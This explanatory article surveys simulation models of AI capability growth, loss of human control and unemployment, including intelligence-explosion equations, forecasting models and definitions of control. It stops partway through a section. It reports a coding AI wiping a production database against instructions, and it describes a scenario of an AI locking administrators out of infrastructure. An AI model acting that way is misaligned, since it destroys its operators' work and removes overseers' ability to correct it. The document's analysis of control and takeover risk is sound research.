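# Simulation models of AI capability growth and loss of human control

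## What these simulations are and what they mean by human control

Simulation models of AI capability growth and loss of human control are small mathematical models, run on a computer, in which AI systems grow more capable and society responds. Firms hire or dismiss people, output rises, public trust rises or falls, governments regulate or hold back, and the people who check AI systems keep up or fall behind. Both economists and AI safety researchers build these models. Almost all are stylised, meaning that the modeller simplifies on purpose to show how a mechanism works, not to forecast exact values. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and warns that the results "put no numbers on real markets". Other modellers calibrate, meaning that they choose numbers that make the model match observed data, though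 for much of this subject there is little data to match.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

A credit-card debt has most of the parts such a model needs. The balance is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Purchases and interest are flows into it and repayments are a flow out, each measured in dollars per month. Suppose the card charges 2% a month and the holder spends $250 and repays $350. Those three numbers are parameters, which the modeller fixes before the run. With D for the balance, the rate of change is

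dD/dt = 0.02D + 250 − 350 = 0.02D − 100

Interest creates a reinforcing feedback because it adds to the debt on which later interest is charged. At $5,000, interest equals repayments and the balance stays constant, which is what equilibrium means in this kind of model. This equilibrium is unstable. Someone who owes $4,900 will eventually clear the debt, but someone who owes $5,100 never will, because the interest exceeds the repayments. So $5,000 is also a tipping point, a level beyond which the system moves toward a different long-run outcome.

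Now let the holder react. She spends $500 a month, less five cents for every dollar she owes. At a balance of $5,000 that comes to the same $250 as before, but the equation becomes

dD/dt = 150 − 0.03D

Her spending cuts are a balancing feedback, and here they outweigh the interest. The equilibrium is still $5,000, but the debt now returns to it from either side. A delay makes the debt overshoot. Suppose it has stood at $6,000 for a year and she always reacts to the balance from twelve months earlier. The debt falls below $5,000 just before the end of the third year and starts rising again only later, because she is still cutting her spending in response to debt she has already paid off. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, includes delays like this at every step between an AI incident and the law that responds to it.

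At each time step, a computer works out each flow from the current stocks, multiplies it by the length of the step and adds the result to the stocks. Starting from $6,000, with a step of one month and no delay, the holder who never reacts owes $6,020 after one month, $6,040.40 after two and $8,281 after five years. The holder who reacts owes $5,970 after one month, $5,940.90 after two and $5,161 after five years. Larger models work the same way with more stocks. The step has to be short compared with the fastest process in the model, or numerical errors can be mistaken for the model's behaviour.

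### Three kinds of model

The card example is a differential-equation model. A system dynamics model is the same kind of model drawn as a diagram of stocks and flows, usually with many feedback loops. The AI Safety Camp team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, where a capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence. The team acknowledges that a smooth equation can only represent AI scandals as an average "incident rate", although real scandals arrive as sudden headlines.

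Agent-based models simulate individuals rather than averages. Fofanah's market has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms with eight positions each. In each period, in this order, AI workers arrive, some jobs end, firms adjust their number of positions, workers apply, firms screen and hire, and firms replace people with AI where that is profitable. The program has no equation for unemployment; it calculates the rate by counting unemployed people at the end of the period. A modeller can also write one theory in both forms. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), on what happens to human skill when people delegate to AI, has a pair of differential equations for capability and delegation, and also a version with 100 simulated people, 200 time steps and random crises. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) falls between the two kinds. Its simulated people influence one another's trust in institutions,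 and the level of trust affects the rate of AI controversies.

In the third kind, people and firms optimise. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, links investment in AI to computing power, computing power to the automation of tasks, and automation to economic output, part of which goes back into AI. An imaginary social planner chooses how much to save and invest so as to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. The best investment today depends on what AI will be worth decades from now, so the solver has to find the whole path at once instead of calculating it step by step. Equilibrium also has a different meaning here, since economists usually use the word for a state in which nobody would gain by choosing differently, even if quantities keep growing. Fofanah's firms are a halfway case because they compare the expected gain from one more position with the cost of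 advertising it, but the simulation does not solve for an equilibrium.

The kind of simulation matters a lot for loss of control, because a planner with perfect foresight does not make mistakes. *GATE* has an optional "myopic" planner who undervalues the wider benefits of AI research and therefore invests too little, but its equations do not include the opposite mistake of building AI that people cannot control.

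The models also measure capability differently, so a tenfold rise in one model's measure is not equivalent to a tenfold rise in another's. In *GATE*, the key quantity is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the quality of AI software, which feeds back into the research that improves it. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* uses an index of the AI labour that goes into building more AI, scaled so that at a value of 1, removing the AI would roughly halve progress.

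### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

A Monte Carlo run repeats one model many times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges. EleutherAI, a research group, draws its uncertain parameters this way and plots the median path inside a band that contains 85% of the trajectories. *The enrichment paradox* covers between 2,400 and 10,000 combinations of parameters, mostly with 30 to 50 repeats of each. It uses repeats because its simulated people also behave randomly, so a single run could mislead.

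Those repeats account for random variation within the model, but not for uncertainty about its parameters. Fofanah runs each configuration 30 times, with and without AI workers, and finds that AI workers raise unemployment by 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.6). That interval would be just as narrow if the parameters were badly wrong.

A model's structure, meaning which quantities affect which and by what equation, is also uncertain. The two card holders had the same interest rate, repayments and starting debt, but their outcomes diverged because debt affected spending in one case and not in the other. In Fofanah's market, halving the efficiency with which job seekers find openings lowers the unemployment effect to 3.4 points, and doubling it raises the effect to 4.8. Removing firms' ability to create and cut positions, which is a structural change, raises it to 23.7.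 Some parameters matter more than search efficiency does (the responsiveness of demand to price moves the same effect between 0.3 and 7.2 points), but no number of random parameter draws from the original model would have shown what happens when its structure changes.

A Monte Carlo band can therefore look like a full account of uncertainty while leaving out the larger part. EleutherAI's model has a parameter for leakage, the rate at which well-behaved AI development accidentally produces badly behaved systems. Its value varies between runs but stays constant within each run, although the modellers think it would change in reality. Li and colleagues show that results can vary a lot even when the growth equation is agreed. They start with a smooth growth law in which capability becomes infinite on a single date. They then replace the smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at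 random moments, keep the average rate of logarithmic growth the same, and get a whole distribution of dates. They say that what counts as one improvement is a modelling choice, and it affects the results. The average wait for capability to double the first time is 3.97 months if each improvement adds 1%, and 14.95 months if each one multiplies capability by ten.

### Control as the ability to correct and stop AI

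"Loss of control" has at least two different meanings in this literature. In the narrower one, control is something people exercise over AI systems. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it as the combined ability of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to understand, check, limit and interrupt AI behaviour. This is close to what modellers mean by oversight capacity. Sienicki and Sienicki subtract control from capability to get a gap, though they acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale. In an extension of their growth model, Li and colleagues instead divide oversight capacity by capability and call the result the control margin.

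The two formulas can give opposite results. If capability goes from 10 to 100 while oversight capacity goes from 8 to 90, the gap widens from 2 to 10, but the margin improves from 0.8 to 0.9. Whether oversight is falling behind in such a run therefore depends on which formula the modeller chose. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

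EleutherAI measures control by its results, using the share of AI labour that is uncooperative. Uncooperative roughly means behaviour that a sufficiently mature audit would flag and that tends to reproduce itself in the next generation of AI systems. A good outcome is one where this share stays low forever, with the threshold set at 10%, which the modellers call somewhat arbitrary. Their central estimate settles at about 25%, which counts as a failure but would pass if the threshold were 30%.

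Official definitions differ as well. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by experts from many countries, requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The Loss of Control Playbook from Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to a real case in which a coding AI wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The case fits the EU definition, read literally, but not the Safety Report's, because regaining control was easy.

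Their answer is to split loss of control into degrees according to severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here, and Stix and colleagues would not call it loss of control at all.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
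- Strict loss of control is as severe as an event can be and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The boundaries come from a review of 130 works. It yielded 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Eight of these fell in the Bounded class and four in the Strict class. An event that causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage is a Deviation, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level emergencies. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both of the scheme's axes. As a result, a brief disaster and a milder one that lasts decades can land on the same spot. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of scope because they consider it too uncertain for their method. A scale based on economic damage would have trouble measuring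 it anyway, because people could lose their influence in a booming economy.

### Control as influence over the economy, the state and culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines that possibility. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long without failing. In the US, wages have made up around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate them and give them a say. Ideologies, even vicious ones, have needed living followers to spread them.

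AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes the second support. It also weakens the first, because a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' work. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one domain then lead to losses in others, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion. All of this can happen without any AI system rebelling, even if each system does what its designers intend.

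Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may get richer, but their share of influence shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, land or energy because the economy puts these resources to other uses.

The strength of this argument depends mostly on the second support. If elections, courts and redistribution could keep institutions decent by themselves, losing the economy's dependence on human work would be painful but survivable. Kulveit and colleagues say this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also means that no historical case can test their claim directly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people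 slowly lose power. Gradual loss of control has nevertheless become a standard category, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats it separately from the sudden kind.

The argument is almost entirely verbal. Its one numerical illustration is a simplified curve in which the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero in a fixed time, and wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. The fall to zero is assumed, but the path of wages follows from it and suggests that rising pay would be poor evidence that all is well. To simulate the rest of the argument, a modeller needs stocks that represent human influence. Some of these, such as labour's share of income, are easy to define, but a culture's dependence on its human members is very hard to define. Permanence is also difficult to model, because Sienicki and Sienicki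 count disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic way to take authority back. The modeller therefore has to show that the system has passed a tipping point, not just that human influence is falling.

### One run, two verdicts

In a hypothetical twenty-year run, capability grows fiftyfold and oversight capacity sixtyfold, so the control margin improves by a fifth. AI systems follow their instructions, and the uncooperative share never passes 3%. Output grows twelvefold while labour's share of it drops from 60% to 6%, which leaves total wages a fifth higher than at the start. By EleutherAI's measure, people keep control throughout, and nothing in the run would register even as a Deviation. By the standard of Kulveit and colleagues, the same run shows well-advanced relative disempowerment. EleutherAI states that its model does not track gradual disempowerment. If a few thousand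 owners give the AI systems their instructions, then some humans have kept control while most have lost it, and neither measure captures that difference.

Conversely, a loss of control can leave society's dependence on people unchanged in the long run. In one scenario in the Playbook, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the machines offline. This counts as Bounded loss of control, but a year later wages, elections and culture might depend on people exactly as much as before.

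None of the main models contains all the parts needed to represent both meanings of human control. In the table, a model counts as including capability only if its own equations make capability grow. EleutherAI's model uses the growth of AI labour to measure time and does not predict that growth. The AI Safety Camp model includes public grievance where others include trust.

| Model | Kind | Capability | Jobs | Trust | Human skill | Oversight |
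|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Differential equations, random steps | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| *GATE* | Optimising | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fofanah | Agent-based | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Stability of AI Governance Systems* | Coupled trust and controversy | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *The enrichment paradox* | Differential equations, agent-based | No | No | No | Yes | No |
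| EleutherAI | Differential equations | Clock only | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* | System dynamics | Yes | No | Grievance | No | Yes |

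## How the models make AI capability grow

A model that computes AI's effects on jobs or human control first needs values for AI capability over time. The modeller can supply these as an input, as EleutherAI does, or have the model calculate them. Models that calculate them mostly use the same feedback loop, in which AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, the improved systems do more of it, and progress speeds up.

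Part of this loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

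The potential workforce is large because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models use around 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. OpenAI could therefore run enough AI to do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in this estimate, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

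### The growth equation

The usual equation for the loop is

dA/dt = c·A^(1+e)

Here A is capability and c is its growth rate when A equals 1. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c·A^e. If e is zero, capability grows by the same percentage every year. As capability grows, that percentage rises if e is positive and falls if e is negative.

Take c = 0.5 a year and A = 1 at the start. The solutions are:

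- For e = −0.5, A = (1 + t/4)², which reaches 4 after four years.
- For e = 0, A = exp(t/2), which reaches about 7.4 after four years.
- For e = 0.5, A = 1/(1 − t/4)², which goes to infinity at year four.

| Year | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

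Capability reaches infinity because its doublings keep getting shorter. With e = 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. For any positive e, a run that starts at A = 1 reaches infinity at time 1/(c·e). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same formula to give the latest possible date for anything that grows at least this fast.

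After one year the highest of the three runs is only 14% above the lowest, so early measurements would hardly tell them apart.

### What e stands for

The exponent combines two effects that economists of innovation usually write separately. With E for the amount of research labour, and leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = E^λ·A^(1−β)

The parameter λ is the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

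While people do all the research, E does not depend on A, so e is −β and growth slows unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does all the research and the effective number of researchers is proportional to A, E^λ is proportional to A^λ and e becomes λ − β. Full automation therefore raises e by λ even if the research is as hard as before, but e is above zero only if λ is larger than β.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three fields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e = 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace at which better software has made training more efficient. Progress is then ten times as fast after about 17 months. If doubling times kept shrinking at the same rate, the model would reach infinity two months later.

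These inputs are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio λ/β, which exceeds 1 whenever e is positive, run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three fields the 90% interval extends below 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which conflicts with the standard theory that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, e drops to 0.28 and the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew fast throughout the period behind the estimates, so some of the progress credited to ideas may have come from hardware, which would make the true e lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make the true e higher.

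### What keeps growth finite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation can still be useful if it describes a long stretch of the growth before some limit takes effect.

Experiments are one such limit. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and adding AI researchers does not add computing power. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments keep predicting what works at large scale, better software alone might be enough. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They also mention limits from training data, research tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more.

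Energy and money also limit capability growth. Jafari and colleagues translate a facility's power supply, cooling, memory and data bandwidth into a maximum rate of improvement. They model capital as growing through reinvestment and shrinking through depreciation and the cost of deploying AI. Reinvestment can produce runaway growth only if returns rise more than proportionally with capital and capital is above a critical level.

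A modeller can represent a ceiling by multiplying the growth in the e = 0.5 run by (1 − A/100), so that capability levels off at 100. The run then passes 50 after three years and nine months, reaches about 73 at year four and takes roughly another three months to reach 90. Capability stays finite, but most of the rise still happens within a year. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Ord lists several candidates, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data. An explosion could stall at any of these long before it reached the limits of intelligence.

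### How long one round takes

The equation also assumes that a slightly better AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to build the better AI first. Ord argues that most models neglect the generation time, his term for how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes.

To see the effect, let the e = 0.5 run use its improvements only once every six months. Each round adds half a year's growth at the old level:

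A(next) = A + 0.25·A^1.5

With six-month rounds, capability is about 18 at year four, when it becomes infinite in the continuous run. It reaches 92 at year five and roughly 1,700 at year six. The continuous run reached 1,600 just before year four, so the rounds delay growth to that level by about two years. They also keep capability finite at every date, because a finite number of finite jumps has a finite sum. The six-month step is an assumption about how AI development works, whereas an overlong step in the credit-card example would have been a numerical error.

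Ord proves that capability in a model of this kind reaches infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The rounds of improvement must shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and capability must grow without limit from round to round. The size of each improvement matters little. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, their speed reaches infinity after four years. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would have no limit, and even very large jumps in capability would not take it to infinity by any fixed date.

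There is probably a limit to how short each round of AI improvement can become. Designing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades, and improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes months. Changes to the software around a finished model can take seconds, but they are only a small part of AI research. If each round improves capability by a constant proportion, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

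A rising growth rate does not imply a singularity. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and the pattern continues, it eventually outpaces any exponential but is still finite on every date. Ord does not find this reassuring about safety. Even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, every year would bring a decade of progress.

### The AI Futures Model

The equation can't predict dates until someone estimates its parameters. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) attempts this in far more detail. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group says that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

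The model takes as inputs the future paths of computing power and human research labour at a leading AI company. Research improves the software, and software quality and training compute together determine effective compute, a measure *GATE* also uses. Effective compute determines how much of the coding work AI can do. The model separately tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding gets experiments running sooner and better taste makes each one more valuable, so both speed up the research that improves the software.

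Five milestones mark the path:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human's research taste and can do all AI research without people.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
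- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The modellers say their translation from research ability to general ability is very rough, which matters for anyone who wants to use the later milestones in a model of jobs.

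After full automation, growth depends on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, the same balance that e summarises. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, growth slows until more computing power becomes available. In the December 2025 runs that used the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, 26% went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. He used his own judgement to raise this to 30%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy.

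To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the first version extrapolated time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures these horizons as the time a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete. The modellers extend this trend and guess how long a horizon full coding automation requires. Their December 2025 estimate was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 from their previous model. Most of the shift came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up research, and a smaller part came from new evidence.

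The dates have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from measurement, since he now put the doubling time of the horizon at 4 months instead of 5.5. It also reflected his opinion of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him enough that he cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

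In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, and added methods based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The three methods produced similar dates. After weighing them with everything else they knew, the forecasters had medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

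In November 2026, new evidence contradicted the model. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

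One of the forecasters' methods keeps only the Monte Carlo runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these runs is February 2027. This is a sensible way to use new data, but it relies on a small share of the runs from a model that has just failed a test, and the forecasters have not settled on an explanation for the failure. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The METR estimate behind these dates is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold.

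### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, manages with eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, wanted to know how much of the result depends on the detail. Software efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α·C^ζ·S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of the work doubles the labour on each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to computing power. The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C times S, increases, but it never reaches 100%.

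With parameters drawn at random from plausible ranges, the median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, software in most runs is at least 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. These gains occur even though Kwa's assumptions rule out an explosion, since growth cannot become faster than exponential unless its inputs do. Very large gains in capability therefore don't depend on a positive e.

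METR also criticizes the AI Futures Model, as it stood at the time, because a single parameter could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", describes whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Suppose the first doubling takes one unit of progress. Ten doublings then take 10 units if the difficulty stays constant, 6.5 if each is 10% easier than the last, and 15.9 if each is 10% harder. The data cover too few doublings to show which case is right, and Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely. The switch to coding uplift in August partly answers this criticism, because whether the trend is faster than exponential matters much less with that measure.

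Kwa's own model is most sensitive to β, the rising difficulty of research, and to how quickly gains in capability turn into automation. He calls his values for both "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking people. Because he also based the structure on the AI Futures Model, the two models' agreement on 2032 is weaker confirmation than it looks. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and considers a test against past data infeasible, because AI did little of the research before 2025. He also leaves out research taste as a separate skill, so the model does not cover the step from automated research to superintelligence.

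The equation still helps interpret the November estimate. With α = 0.2, a 1.7-fold increase in effective labour speeds up research by only 11%. Speeding up research 1.7-fold takes a 14-fold increase in labour, or 93% automation. Even with α = 0.35, the highest value in Kwa's ranges, it takes 78% automation. Kwa's runs started in January 2026 with 25% to 50% automation. So if the November estimate is right, either automation has advanced remarkably fast or labour matters more than he assumed.

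### Why a six-week delay shifts the dates by days

Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model to estimate how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which he considers slightly too low.

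The figure is small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and its existing AI systems keep looking for better methods, and the January training run can use whatever they find. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. By a rough calculation (not Lifland's), if research with the existing systems is 6% slower than it would be with the new model, the company loses about two and a half days of progress over the 42 days. In an equation where growth depends only on current capability, that loss delays every later milestone by the same two and a half days, even during an explosion. Halting all research for six weeks would delay them by the full six weeks.

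The result therefore depends on the structural assumption that one model more or less makes little difference to the speed of research. If training runs were the main bottleneck, the delay would be closer to six weeks. The estimate also counts only time, not what a company might do for safety with the extra weeks.

Rules that apply to every new model have much larger effects in the same framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are more than twice as long as the wait because the rule adds time to every round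 of the loop. In Ord's terms, it lengthens the generation time, which postponing a single training run does not. Limiting the ingredients of research has an even larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping the computing power for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosion by about a year.

### What the capability number measures

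A has had no unit so far, and the shape of its growth depends partly on which unit is chosen. On a logarithmic scale, the e = 0 run is a straight line instead of an exponential, though the e = 0.5 run still reaches infinity at year four. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but roughly exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of those odds.

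Other changes of scale can turn an infinite value into a finite one. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity, which on another scale means its accuracy reaches 100%. He thinks METR's time horizon behaves much like this, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test, not infinite intelligence. A system could reach that point and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

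If A instead measures efficiency, as the number of AI researchers that a given set of computers can run, the equation describes explosive growth in the amount of labour. But Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, looks more objective. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity became a policy question at the end of November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph that shows prediction improving much faster over the past year or so. He proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI.

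*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, and they do not show which dangerous tasks a model can perform. They also miss progress outside pretraining. Perplexity has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so scores badly on ordinary text.

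Progress outside pretraining would be a particular problem for a simulation that uses perplexity as its measure of capability, A. Developers who had reached a perplexity limit could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The simulation would then show no growth in capability while AI systems kept getting better at research.

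## From capability to unemployment and economic adjustment

A rise in AI capability affects the wider economy in steps. Firms adopt the new systems, the systems take over tasks, some jobs disappear and others appear, and wages and spending adjust. Part of the extra output then goes back into AI, which raises capability again. Economists have modelled each of these steps, but their models give widely different results for unemployment, mostly because each one simplifies a different step.

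### Capability and adoption

An AI system that can do a bookkeeper's work does not affect bookkeepers until firms buy it, connect it to their accounts and reorganise the work around it. A model therefore needs separate variables for what AI can do and what firms use it for. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of respondents used generative AI weekly and 11% used it daily, although almost everyone could use the same systems.

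The simplest equation for the lag is

da/dt = k(P − a)

Here P is the share of tasks that AI could do at a profit, a is the share it actually does, and k is the rate at which firms close the gap. If k is 0.25 a year and a new generation of AI raises P from 10% to 50%, a rises from 10% to 19% after one year and 39% after five. Automation would continue for years even if capability stopped improving after the release.

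The lag makes employment figures a poor early warning. AI companies adopt their own systems first, so AI could take over most AI research before it displaces many people elsewhere.

Automated tasks also do not translate directly into lost jobs. If AI takes over 40% of the work in some service, the same output needs 40% fewer hours of human work. But if the lower price raises demand by two-thirds, employment stays the same. This is why the unemployment effect in Fofanah's simulated market depended so strongly on how buyers respond to price.

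### The unemployment equation

Let s be the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. With u for the unemployment rate,

du/dt = s(1 − u) − fu

Unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at

u = s/(s + f)

With a job-loss rate s of 1% and a job-finding rate f of 19%, unemployment settles at 5%. If the job-loss rate doubles to 2%, unemployment settles at 9.5%. If the job-finding rate also halves, to 9.5%, unemployment settles at 17.4%. Halving the job-finding rate alone would also bring unemployment to 9.5%, because the level at which it settles depends only on the ratio of the two rates. AI can therefore raise unemployment without increasing dismissals if firms hire less.

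Unlike a lasting change in the rates, a one-off shock raises unemployment only temporarily. If AI destroyed a tenth of all jobs in one month and both rates then returned to normal, unemployment would jump from 5% to 14.5% but fall back below 6% within a year.

That recovery depends on f staying constant, meaning that hiring rises in proportion to the number of people looking for work. If vacancies stayed fixed, nearly three times as many people would compete for the same openings, and f would fall. The equation also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so employment could fall a lot while the unemployment rate barely moved.

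### *GATE*: machines take time to install, people do not

Epoch AI's *GATE* covers more of the chain from AI capability to economic adjustment than most models. It has one module each for AI development, automation and the wider economy, and its planner makes all the investment decisions.

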